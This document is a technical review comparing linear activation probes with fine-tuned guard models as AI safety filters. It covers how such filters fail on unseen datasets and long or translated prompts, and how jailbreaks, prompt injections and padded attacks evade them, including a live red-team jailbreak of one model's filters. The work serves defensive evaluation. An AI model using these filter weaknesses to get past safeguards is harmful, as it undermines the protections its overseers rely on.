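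Without averaging the probe's scores over a window of tokens, one token with a very high score could block a harmless answer. With a window of 16 tokens, which worked best, the probe has to detect evidence of harm over a stretch of text. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window and requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

They also changed the loss, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe judges every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. An ordinary loss treats the shared paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 there. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the cross-entropy loss at each position by

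wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The setting τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and they use τ = 1.

In an exchange with three positions that score −4, −4 and +2, the weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores at the start add little to the loss, which is 0.15, compared with 2.72 for a plain average. If it is harmless, the false alarm at the end accounts for nearly all of the loss, which is 2.12 instead of 0.72. This weighting suits a filter that stops the answer as soon as it flags anything, because a single false alarm cuts off a harmless exchange, however well the probe scores the other positions.

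Probes trained without the window or the weighting let the most attacks through. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best.

However, the weighting makes the classifier harder to audit because the loss is no longer convex. In a harmful exchange with two positions, scores of +5 and −5 give a loss below 0.01, and so do −5 and +5. Halfway between these solutions, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training from different starting points can therefore produce different weights, and an auditor who repeats it may not reach the same loss, whereas with ordinary logistic regression they should.

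### Probes against fine-tuned classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the classifiers had been trained on exchanges from these people. They compared the probe, which used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, with two separate language models fine-tuned for the same task, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of that size. They set the thresholds so that each of the three filters refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

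Fewer attacks got past the probe than past the extra-small classifier, and almost as few as got past the Haiku classifier. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%. (This can't be converted directly into recall, because it also depends on how many of the attempts would have failed without any filter.)

Unlike most of the word-count results, this test covers AI answers as well as prompts, and the comparison uses a strict threshold. The deep models used for comparison were also fine-tuned on data from the same source. This test is therefore probably the best evidence that a linear final step can be enough for an output filter.

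The result still falls short of the standard for a match. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the two filters it was compared with, even though all three flagged the same share of WildChat conversations. An operator who checked only ordinary conversations would miss this difference, though biologists and chemists would notice it. The exchanges also covered only one narrow group of topics, and the attackers had been trying to get past other filters, not this probe.

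The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The probe's exact dimensions hardly matter, because a probe with twice as many weights would still need only about a ten-thousandth of the classifier's computation.

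### Retraining one layer

The 2025 study's results for probes were less impressive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their filters on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They measured recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on harmful prompts that included about 2,500 from people attacking other filters. They compared the probes with fine-tuned models of several sizes from the same family as the guarded model.

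| Filter | Extra cost, as a share of running the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | about 0.1% | Worse than the smallest fine-tuned model (0.6%) |
| Probe with a moving average | about 0.1% | Between fine-tuned models costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | about 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | about 4% | Similar to a fine-tuned model costing 25% |

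Some of the costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

To retrain one layer, they copied the model's final layer and fine-tuned the copy to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not". The original layer stayed in place, so the model's ordinary answers didn't change. The copy receives the same activations as the original. It can combine them in nonlinear ways and compare different tokens, and it clearly beat the probes. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement.

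This suggests that a model's activations contain more information about harm than those probes extracted, and that one more ordinary network layer was enough to extract most of it. The later probe with all layers and the weighted loss may have closed part of that gap, but we can't tell how much because the two studies used different models and test data. Comparing that probe directly with one retrained layer would help anyone who wants to keep the final step linear.

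The small fine-tuned models might also have done better with more training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained each model on an amount of data proportional to its size, but a company that planned to run a small model on all its traffic would probably train it for much longer.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

Plain linear probes did much worse than other probes when Kramár and colleagues compared them on prompts about cyberattacks. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were trained on 3,175 prompts.

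The alternatives start by passing each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a new list of numbers yⱼ. An attention probe then computes

z = Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

where training sets both v and q. The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much the token counts. A mean probe gives every token the same weight, while an attention probe can ignore most of a text and concentrate on the part that matters. It can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. A MultiMax probe takes only the highest-scoring token for each head. A rolling attention probe learns from attention-weighted averages over short windows of tokens.

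None of these alternatives is linear, because they start with a small network and the weight they give each token depends on the text.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed short attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
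| Rolling attention probe, with the MultiMax rule in use | 0.5% | 8.1% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also covers long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss.

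On short prompts, the mean linear probe missed somewhat more attacks than the attention probe and raised over three times as many false alarms (about 10,500 per million harmless prompts, compared with 3,000). Most of its other errors were missed attacks in long prompts and known jailbreaks. The moving average caught nearly all of those but flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. In the 2025 Anthropic study, however, the moving average clearly beat the mean. How well the moving average works seems to depend on how much harmless text resembles the attacks, and cybersecurity is especially hard because defenders and attackers discuss the same things.

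The linear probe was probably undertuned. Kramár and colleagues think their training settings suited probes with many more parameters. They also tested their probes with a different model on open datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. Their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814 there, compared with 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues and 0.975 for the best nonlinear probes. So about four fifths of the gap between their linear probe and the best nonlinear probes on those datasets came from how they trained the linear probe. The same problem may have inflated the gap on cyberattacks, although better training wouldn't stop averaging over a long prompt from diluting a short attack.

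The mean linear probe is easy to reproduce. When Kramár and colleagues trained it from 100 random starting points, its median error was 6.4% and its lowest was 6.1%. For one nonlinear probe, the median was 7.6% and the lowest 2.2%.

The best probes roughly matched the prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperforms all of them, but in their results table, Flash and Pro have lower errors than that probe. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so the order could easily change. Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini model, did worse than the best nonlinear probes but better than both linear probes.

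Even this comparison gives the probes two advantages. They were trained on thousands of labelled prompts, while the Gemini models had only written instructions. The best probe beat Flash-Lite, but it used activations from Flash, a stronger model. The study looked only at prompts, so we don't know how well these probes would classify answers.

### Earlier classifiers on frozen networks

In 2024, several groups showed that small classifiers, called probes, could do well using the activations of a language model they left unchanged. The models they used and compared against are now old, but readers can still learn a lot from their methods about what probes detect.

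*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter, MULI, that uses the scores a model gives to every possible first token of its answer. After a harmful prompt, tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Cannot", tend to get higher scores, even if the model goes on to comply. MULI converts each token's probability p into ln(p / (1 − p)), puts the results on a common scale and feeds them to logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them close to zero, so relatively few tokens have much influence.

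With Llama 2 as the underlying model, MULI caught 42.5% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.3% for Llama Guard. The test had 4,721 harmless prompts, so that rate allows only four false alarms, which makes the exact figures imprecise. MULI had also trained on other ToxicChat prompts. On a collection it hadn't trained on, it caught about 25%, compared with about 15% for Llama Guard and for OpenAI's moderation service.

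Sawtell and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to one layer of a small model. On a content safety test, the version for the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had only 897 weights and reached an F1 of 0.95. It overtook GPT-4o after 15 training examples. It may have learned so quickly because the test was easy. All the unsafe examples came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so the classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. Real conversations with chatbots differ from lists of harmful requests in many ways unrelated to harm.

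A similar problem affects the strongest result in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024). Galinkin and Sablotny trained random forests, which aren't linear, on embeddings of prompts. Their best one got an F1 of 0.96 on the JailbreakHub test set, while PromptGuard got 0.30. But JailbreakHub and most of the training data came from the same earlier study, so the test prompts probably resembled the training prompts closely. On ToxicChat, the same random forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks and got an F1 of 0.28, while PromptGuard got 0.53.

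### Comparisons with guard models

More recent studies report that classifiers on activations beat guard models by wide margins. Ermellino and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and on BERT, and compared them with guard models on the same tasks:

| Task | Probe on Llama 3.2 | Probe on BERT | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.875 |
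| Code | 0.964 | 0.752 | 0.647 |
| Prompt injection | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.668 |

The figures are F1 scores. Each probe was trained on 500 examples of its own task, while the guard models had no such training. The results therefore mainly show that training on a few hundred examples labelled under the right policy helps a lot, as the word-count classifiers also showed. They don't show that a probe would beat a guard model fine-tuned on the same 500 examples.

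Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the model itself uses the probe's direction to distinguish safe from unsafe text. Their evidence is that unsafe prompts became "safe" when they shifted the activations against that direction. But it was the probe that gave the new verdict. If they move the activations by a distance α against the weights, the probe's score becomes

z − α‖w‖

so a large enough shift must flip the verdict of any linear classifier, whether or not the model uses that direction. To support the claim, they would need to show that the shift changes what the model writes.

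Jiao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by building their detector on the same open models that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard started from. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector averaged a macro F1 of 86.7, against 83.4 for Qwen3Guard. On BeaverTails, which includes AI answers, it scored 84.3 against 80.1. However, Qwen3Guard did better on two of the seven test sets, and Jiao and colleagues had trained their detector on data from all seven. The small neural network that makes the detector's final decision also brings the number of trained parameters to 14 million, far too many for someone to check by hand.

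Small classifiers on activations don't always do better than asking the model itself whether a prompt is harmful. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing classifier of this kind, HSF, on eight language models. HSF's F1 ranged from 73 to 76, while asking the same models directly gave between 83 and 87. HSF reads only the last layer and was designed for jailbreaks, so a better probe might have done well. But the result shows that a model can recognise harm that a classifier on its activations misses.

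### The network under the probe

A probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while the model itself needs about 54 billion. Nearly all the computation that distinguishes a chemistry lesson from a request for a nerve agent happens in the model, and the probe only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. If a probe matches a fine-tuned classifier, the operator doesn't need to run a second network, but this doesn't show that a filter can work without a deep network.

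How well the linear step performs depends heavily on the choice of network. Ermellino and colleagues raised the F1 on code from 0.752 to 0.964 by replacing BERT with Llama 3.2, using the same training examples and the same kinds of classifier. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues measured recall of 9% with GPT-2, 29% with Llama 3 8B and 46% with Llama 2 13B. They found that MULI worked better on models that were harder to jailbreak, which makes sense for a filter that relies on signs of an impending refusal. Operators most need a filter for models with no safety training, but MULI would probably work poorly on them.

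A deep network can also supply the labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the probabilities of a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Labels from their ordinary data pipeline worked about as well, so the probe didn't depend on that classifier. But language models had also generated the data in that pipeline.

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe. A word-count classifier could be used unchanged, although it might classify the new model's answers less accurately. To reproduce a probe's classification, an auditor needs both its weights and the exact version of the model, and even then may not be able to interpret the weights.

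A probe also saves less computation when a business can't access its main model's internals and has to probe a second, open model instead. If the second model has 4 billion parameters, running all of it takes 8 billion operations per token, the same as a fine-tuned classifier of that size, so the probe saves almost nothing. The business could reduce the computation by removing the layers above the one it probes, as Sawtell and colleagues did, or by using a smaller model. MULI needs less access, but it still needs scores for thousands of possible first tokens, so an interface that reveals only the few most likely ones wouldn't be enough.

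## Testing on sources the classifier has never seen

When linear filters have performed nearly as well as deep ones, the test texts have usually come from the same collections as the training texts. Developers gather several datasets, mix them and set aside a random part for testing. The test texts are new to the classifier, but it was trained on many others that the same people collected in the same way, often with the same formatting.

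A crude rule can do well when the training and test data come from the same sources. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied 1,220 actions that AI agents took with software tools. They built a lookup table that records only whether each tool's uses in the training data were mostly safe or mostly unsafe. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test actions came from the same four domains, but only 0.495 when they tested it on a domain they had left out of the training data. Only 17% of the actions used a tool that also appeared in another domain, so the table had no entry for most of the test actions.

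A linear classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its sources in much the same way, and nobody would notice from its score.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this. For each dataset, the tester trains a classifier on all the others and tests it on the one left out.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this test on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless questions and emails. Fomin merged two of the datasets because they use the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds of testing. The classifier was a linear probe that read the activations at the end of the user's message.

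| Model under the probe | AUC, random split | AUC, leaving out one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe rated a random harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious than a random malicious one about 4 times in 1,000 with a random split, and 88 times in 1,000 on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin reports that AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points between the two tests across the four models, though the rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9.

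The official test sets that come with six of the datasets don't solve the problem. The Llama probe's AUC on them was 0.997 because they come from the same sources as the training data. On the jayavibhav dataset, the probe classified 94.5% of the official test prompts correctly, but only 69.1% when Fomin left that dataset out of training. On another dataset, SafeGuard, its accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

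Part of the fall in AUC may arise because Fomin pooled scores from 17 classifiers, some of which may give every prompt a higher score than others would. A harmless prompt can then outscore a malicious one from another dataset just because a different classifier scored it. AUCs calculated within a single dataset don't have this problem. For datasets with both harmless and malicious prompts, they ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so a good part of the fall is probably real.

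The average also hides large differences between sources. The Llama probe classified 81.8% of all prompts correctly, but it caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, and only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The two models had almost the same random-split scores, so a developer who saw only those scores could not have predicted this failure.

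### Learning the source instead of the harm

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A filter that only identified which dataset each prompt came from, and gave it that dataset's more common label, would classify about 90% of the 105,000 prompts correctly.

The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another logistic regression to name the dataset from the Llama activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each number stands for one concept a person can name, such as role-play or email formatting.

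Fomin used these features to look for shortcut features, which predict the label only because of how the training data were collected. The method compares a feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight after training without dataset i, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

rⱼ is near 1 for a feature that keeps about the same weight whichever dataset is left out. It is near zero if the feature's weight depends on one dataset, and negative if leaving out a dataset reverses the weight's sign. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

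Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) counted as shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so they probably served mainly to identify a source. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts. An auditor who checked only how often each feature occurs in harmful text would have accepted those six as signs of harm.

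But removing all 14 shortcut features changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carry much of the same information. So Fomin didn't find that shortcuts cause the poor results on new datasets.

### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on its sources. The last one in the table used Gemma, and the other six used Llama.

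| Remedy | Change in the score on unseen datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
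| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to making up the loss. Fomin didn't try every setting, so a better-tuned version of one of them might recover more of it.

Removing the directions that identify the dataset did the most damage, although it seems like the most direct remedy. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset directions probably did more harm because they also help to detect attacks. About 9% of the safety classifier's weight vector lay within them, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and lowered it by 34 on another.

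A more flexible classifier didn't help either. A small neural network trained on the same Llama activations had an AUC of 0.841 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. The network could fit the peculiarities of its training sources more closely, so a linear final step may be an advantage on new sources.

Suffix probes, which add an instruction to classify the user's message, help somewhat. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found that this raised the AUC by up to about 4 points, averaged over nine unseen datasets, and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. They don't claim that it closes the gap. An instruction to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as one that named malicious and benign classes, though the real names helped at strict thresholds.

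### Deep filters on the same prompts

Fomin also ran four deep filters on these prompts. Prompt Guard 2 is the successor to Meta's small PromptGuard detector, and the ProtectAI and Deepset filters are fine-tuned encoders built to detect prompt injection. The table shows the share of attacks each filter caught. The probe's results come from datasets left out of its training.

| Type of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI | Deepset | Linear probe |
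|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0% | 99.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% | 59.5% |
| Injections hidden in emails or other data | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 53.1% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 15.2% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% | 3.7% |

Each deep filter has serious weaknesses. Deepset's high recall is of little use because it also flagged four fifths of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 missed most of the jailbreaks and injections, but it caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, while the probe caught 64.7% at a similar false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 would be a better choice than the probe for an operator worried mainly about direct requests for dangerous help.

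The comparison with Prompt Guard 2 reverses when both filters have the same false positive rate. When Fomin made the probe's threshold strict enough to match Prompt Guard's 0.4%, the probe caught 45.8% of harmful requests, about 20% of jailbreaks and hidden injections, and 11.5% of password extraction attempts. Prompt Guard caught more in every category except harmful requests.

Some of the deep filters' failures came mainly from testing them on tasks they weren't designed for. ProtectAI's filter isn't meant to detect harmful requests, and Llama Guard's policy doesn't cover most prompt injections. But their developers may have trained them on some of these datasets, which would inflate their scores. A fairer test would fine-tune a deep model on the same 16 datasets as the probe and test it on the seventeenth. Majhi and colleagues ran a similar test using linear models based on word counts,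 and the deep models' performance dropped less than the linear models' did.

Deep filters can also fail badly on new prompts of a type they are meant to detect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models from seven organisations. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks, and suggests that the guard models' training data may have included the benchmarks.

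### Wording or harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether probes detect harm or just typical ways of phrasing harmful requests. They trained SVM probes on activations, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two datasets. On HarmBench, which the probes hadn't trained on, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 29% of harmful requests after training on one dataset and 7.5% after training on another. Probes on larger models did no better.

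A simple word-count classifier was usually over 95% accurate on the same-source tests, so a high score on them doesn't show that a probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary and phrasing.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in each prompt with something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified these prompts as harmless. The Llama probe trained on AdvBench did so for only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probe classified 96% as harmless.

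These probes had clearly learned wording patterns, but that doesn't mean every probe must. The harmless examples used to train these probes came from general collections of instructions and were written in a different style from AdvBench, so the probes could separate the two classes by style alone, and nothing in training favored using harm instead.

More varied training data seem to help a lot. The Llama probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single harmful dataset caught at most 42% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 91%.

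The choice of harmless examples probably matters too. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of these. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on XSTest itself, where harmful and harmless requests look alike. Their probe separated the two in new XSTest prompts with an AUC of 0.997. This was another same-source test, so the score may overstate how well the probe works on other prompts. Still, the activations seem to contain information that the other probes hadn't learned to use.

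Even a probe that ranks similar requests correctly may have no threshold that reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) matched 70 harmful requests with harmless ones about the same material. Probes trained on ordinary datasets could score a harmful request above its partner, but across all the pairs, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped. For example, a harmful request about locks might score 1 and its harmless partner 0, while a harmful request about explosives scores 4 and its partner 3. Any threshold that catches both harmful requests would also flag the harmless one about explosives.

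### Longer inputs

Attacks similar to those in a filter's training data can also appear in much longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts about cyberattacks and tested them on prompts padded with computer code to around 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
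| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Rolling attention probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The mean probe misses nearly all the long attacks because the large amount of harmless code dilutes their scores. Taking the highest score over short windows solves this, since padding can't lower a maximum. But every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If the windows were independent, keeping the false positive rate at 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 9 million per window. The number of windows probably explains why the moving-average probe, which also uses its highest value, flagged so many long harmless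 prompts.

The rolling attention probe largely avoided both problems without training on long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked slightly better, but training it took 22 times the resources because the activations didn't fit in memory. Neither probe is linear, so this comparison doesn't include a linear probe that handles length well.

### Other languages

Balani and Panda trained a linear probe on English prompts only and tested it on machine translations of those prompts into nine languages. With ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the probe's lowest AUC was 0.977, in Amharic. With XSTest, where the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, the AUC was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi, but only 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, where the probe did little better than guessing. These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, and a second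 model gave similar results.

Poor translation probably explains some of this, since Amharic also had the worst translations. Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good when measured by translating them back into English, yet the AUC in Vietnamese was 0.981. That measure covers the whole sentence, so it could miss an error in the one or two words that can determine whether an XSTest request is harmful. Native speakers would need to check the prompts to tell how much of the loss comes from the probe.

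### Real users' prompts

A threshold can fail on a new source even when the classifier still ranks texts fairly well. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. The linear probe then flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the underlying model and the collection of user prompts. On ToxicChat, one of those collections, three of the four other detectors also flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts with every model, including one detector that used no activations. Some deviation from 5% was likely because they set each threshold on only 200 prompts, but deviations this large were not.

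Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% or less but lowered recall. Averaged over 12 families of published jailbreaks, recall fell from 95.4% to 70.5% for the probe on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% for the probe on Vicuna, another open model. At a false positive rate of about 1%, no linear probe averaged more than 42% recall.

One of the 12 families adds a meaningless string of characters to a harmful request. The Llama 2 probe had an AUC of 0.882 on this family, but caught only 0.2% of its attacks at the 5% threshold. Most of the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost all scored below the highest-scoring 5% of those prompts. A simple check for improbable text caught all of these attacks on the same model.

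### Drift over time

Piet and colleagues built a filter by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on jailbreaks and harmless prompts from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023. They then left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts and added those labels to the training data. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining with the correct labels every week did no better, so in this case the operator wouldn't have needed to pay anyone to label prompts after the first month.

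It is less clear whether this works for a linear filter. Piet and colleagues also trained a classification head on top of an unchanged Llama model, the closest thing in their study to a linear probe.

| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Whole model fine-tuned | Classification head only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.9% |
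| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 95.6% |

The cheap classifier kept up with the fine-tuned model when it was retrained on correct labels. When it was retrained on its own labels, it did slightly worse than without retraining, probably because each round taught it some of its earlier mistakes. The fine-tuned model had the same problem when Piet and colleagues started it on one week of labelled data instead of a month. An operator with a cheap filter may therefore save on computation but have to keep paying for labels. The researchers ran each version of the classification head only once, so a difference of less than a point could be chance.

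Real jailbreaks may also change faster than these did. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data were built from 76 templates. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates according to their popularity on a jailbreak website, so many would have reappeared month after month. Two kinds of automatically generated attack were absent from the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the detector retrained weekly caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

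### How to run the test

A tester should remove duplicates, then hold out whole sources. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark was exact duplicates shared between datasets, all of them harmless prompts. The tester should also hold out closely related datasets together. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain only harmful requests, and the probe's accuracy on them was 71% when Fomin held out one at a time but 45% with both held out.

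The same applies to harmless text. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly but 17.4% of the real company emails in the Enron corpus. An operator whose users paste in emails needs to know the second figure. When a held-out source contains only malicious prompts, the tester can follow David and Fomin and compare it with a fixed pool of harmless prompts, so that results are comparable across sources.

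Periods, lengths and languages need their own tests:

- **Periods:** train on everything up to a certain date and test on later text, month by month, to see how soon the filter needs retraining.
- **Lengths:** put the same attacks at the beginning, middle and end of much longer texts, and measure false alarms on long harmless texts too.
- **Languages:** include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and have native speakers check the translations.

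In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so choosing a new one for each dataset would hide much of the failure. The report should give recall and the false positive rate for every held-out group, with the worst result next to the average. A very small group can have the worst result by chance.

Linear filters are easier to test this way. Leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn means training 17 classifiers. With logistic regression, each takes minutes to train once the activations are stored, so an outside auditor could repeat the whole test in a day. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters 17 times is expensive, but comparing the two kinds of filter requires it, because otherwise only the linear one has been tested on sources missing from its training data.

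## Testing against people who try to get past the filter

The held-out datasets in those tests were new to the filters, but nobody had written them to get past a particular filter. Some users will try to do that. Someone whose request for help with a weapon is blocked can reword it and try again.

This changes what a tester has to measure. On an unfamiliar dataset, the miss rate is an average over texts that would have been the same whichever filter the operator had chosen. An adversary searches for the texts that this particular filter misses. If a filter misses 1% of disguised requests and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

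1 − 0.99ᵏ

This comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. But an operator can limit the number of attempts by suspending an account after several blocked requests.

### Fixed tests and live ones

A static test runs the same stored attacks against every filter, while in live red-teaming, people change their attacks based on what the filter blocks.

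Testing a filter with known jailbreaks can give a very different impression of it than having people attack it live. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an outside tester who combined harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same filters live, its red-teamers developed a working jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get complete attacks. The institute cautions that these results were interim and that the time its team took doesn't measure how robust the filters are compared with others.

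Static tests are still useful because they need few resources and let a developer compare two filters on identical items. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on static tests alone can overfit to a limited set of attacks. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, which a tester who only scores stored texts would miss.

### Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities

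Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed results from live red-teaming of a system that includes a linear classifier. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model.

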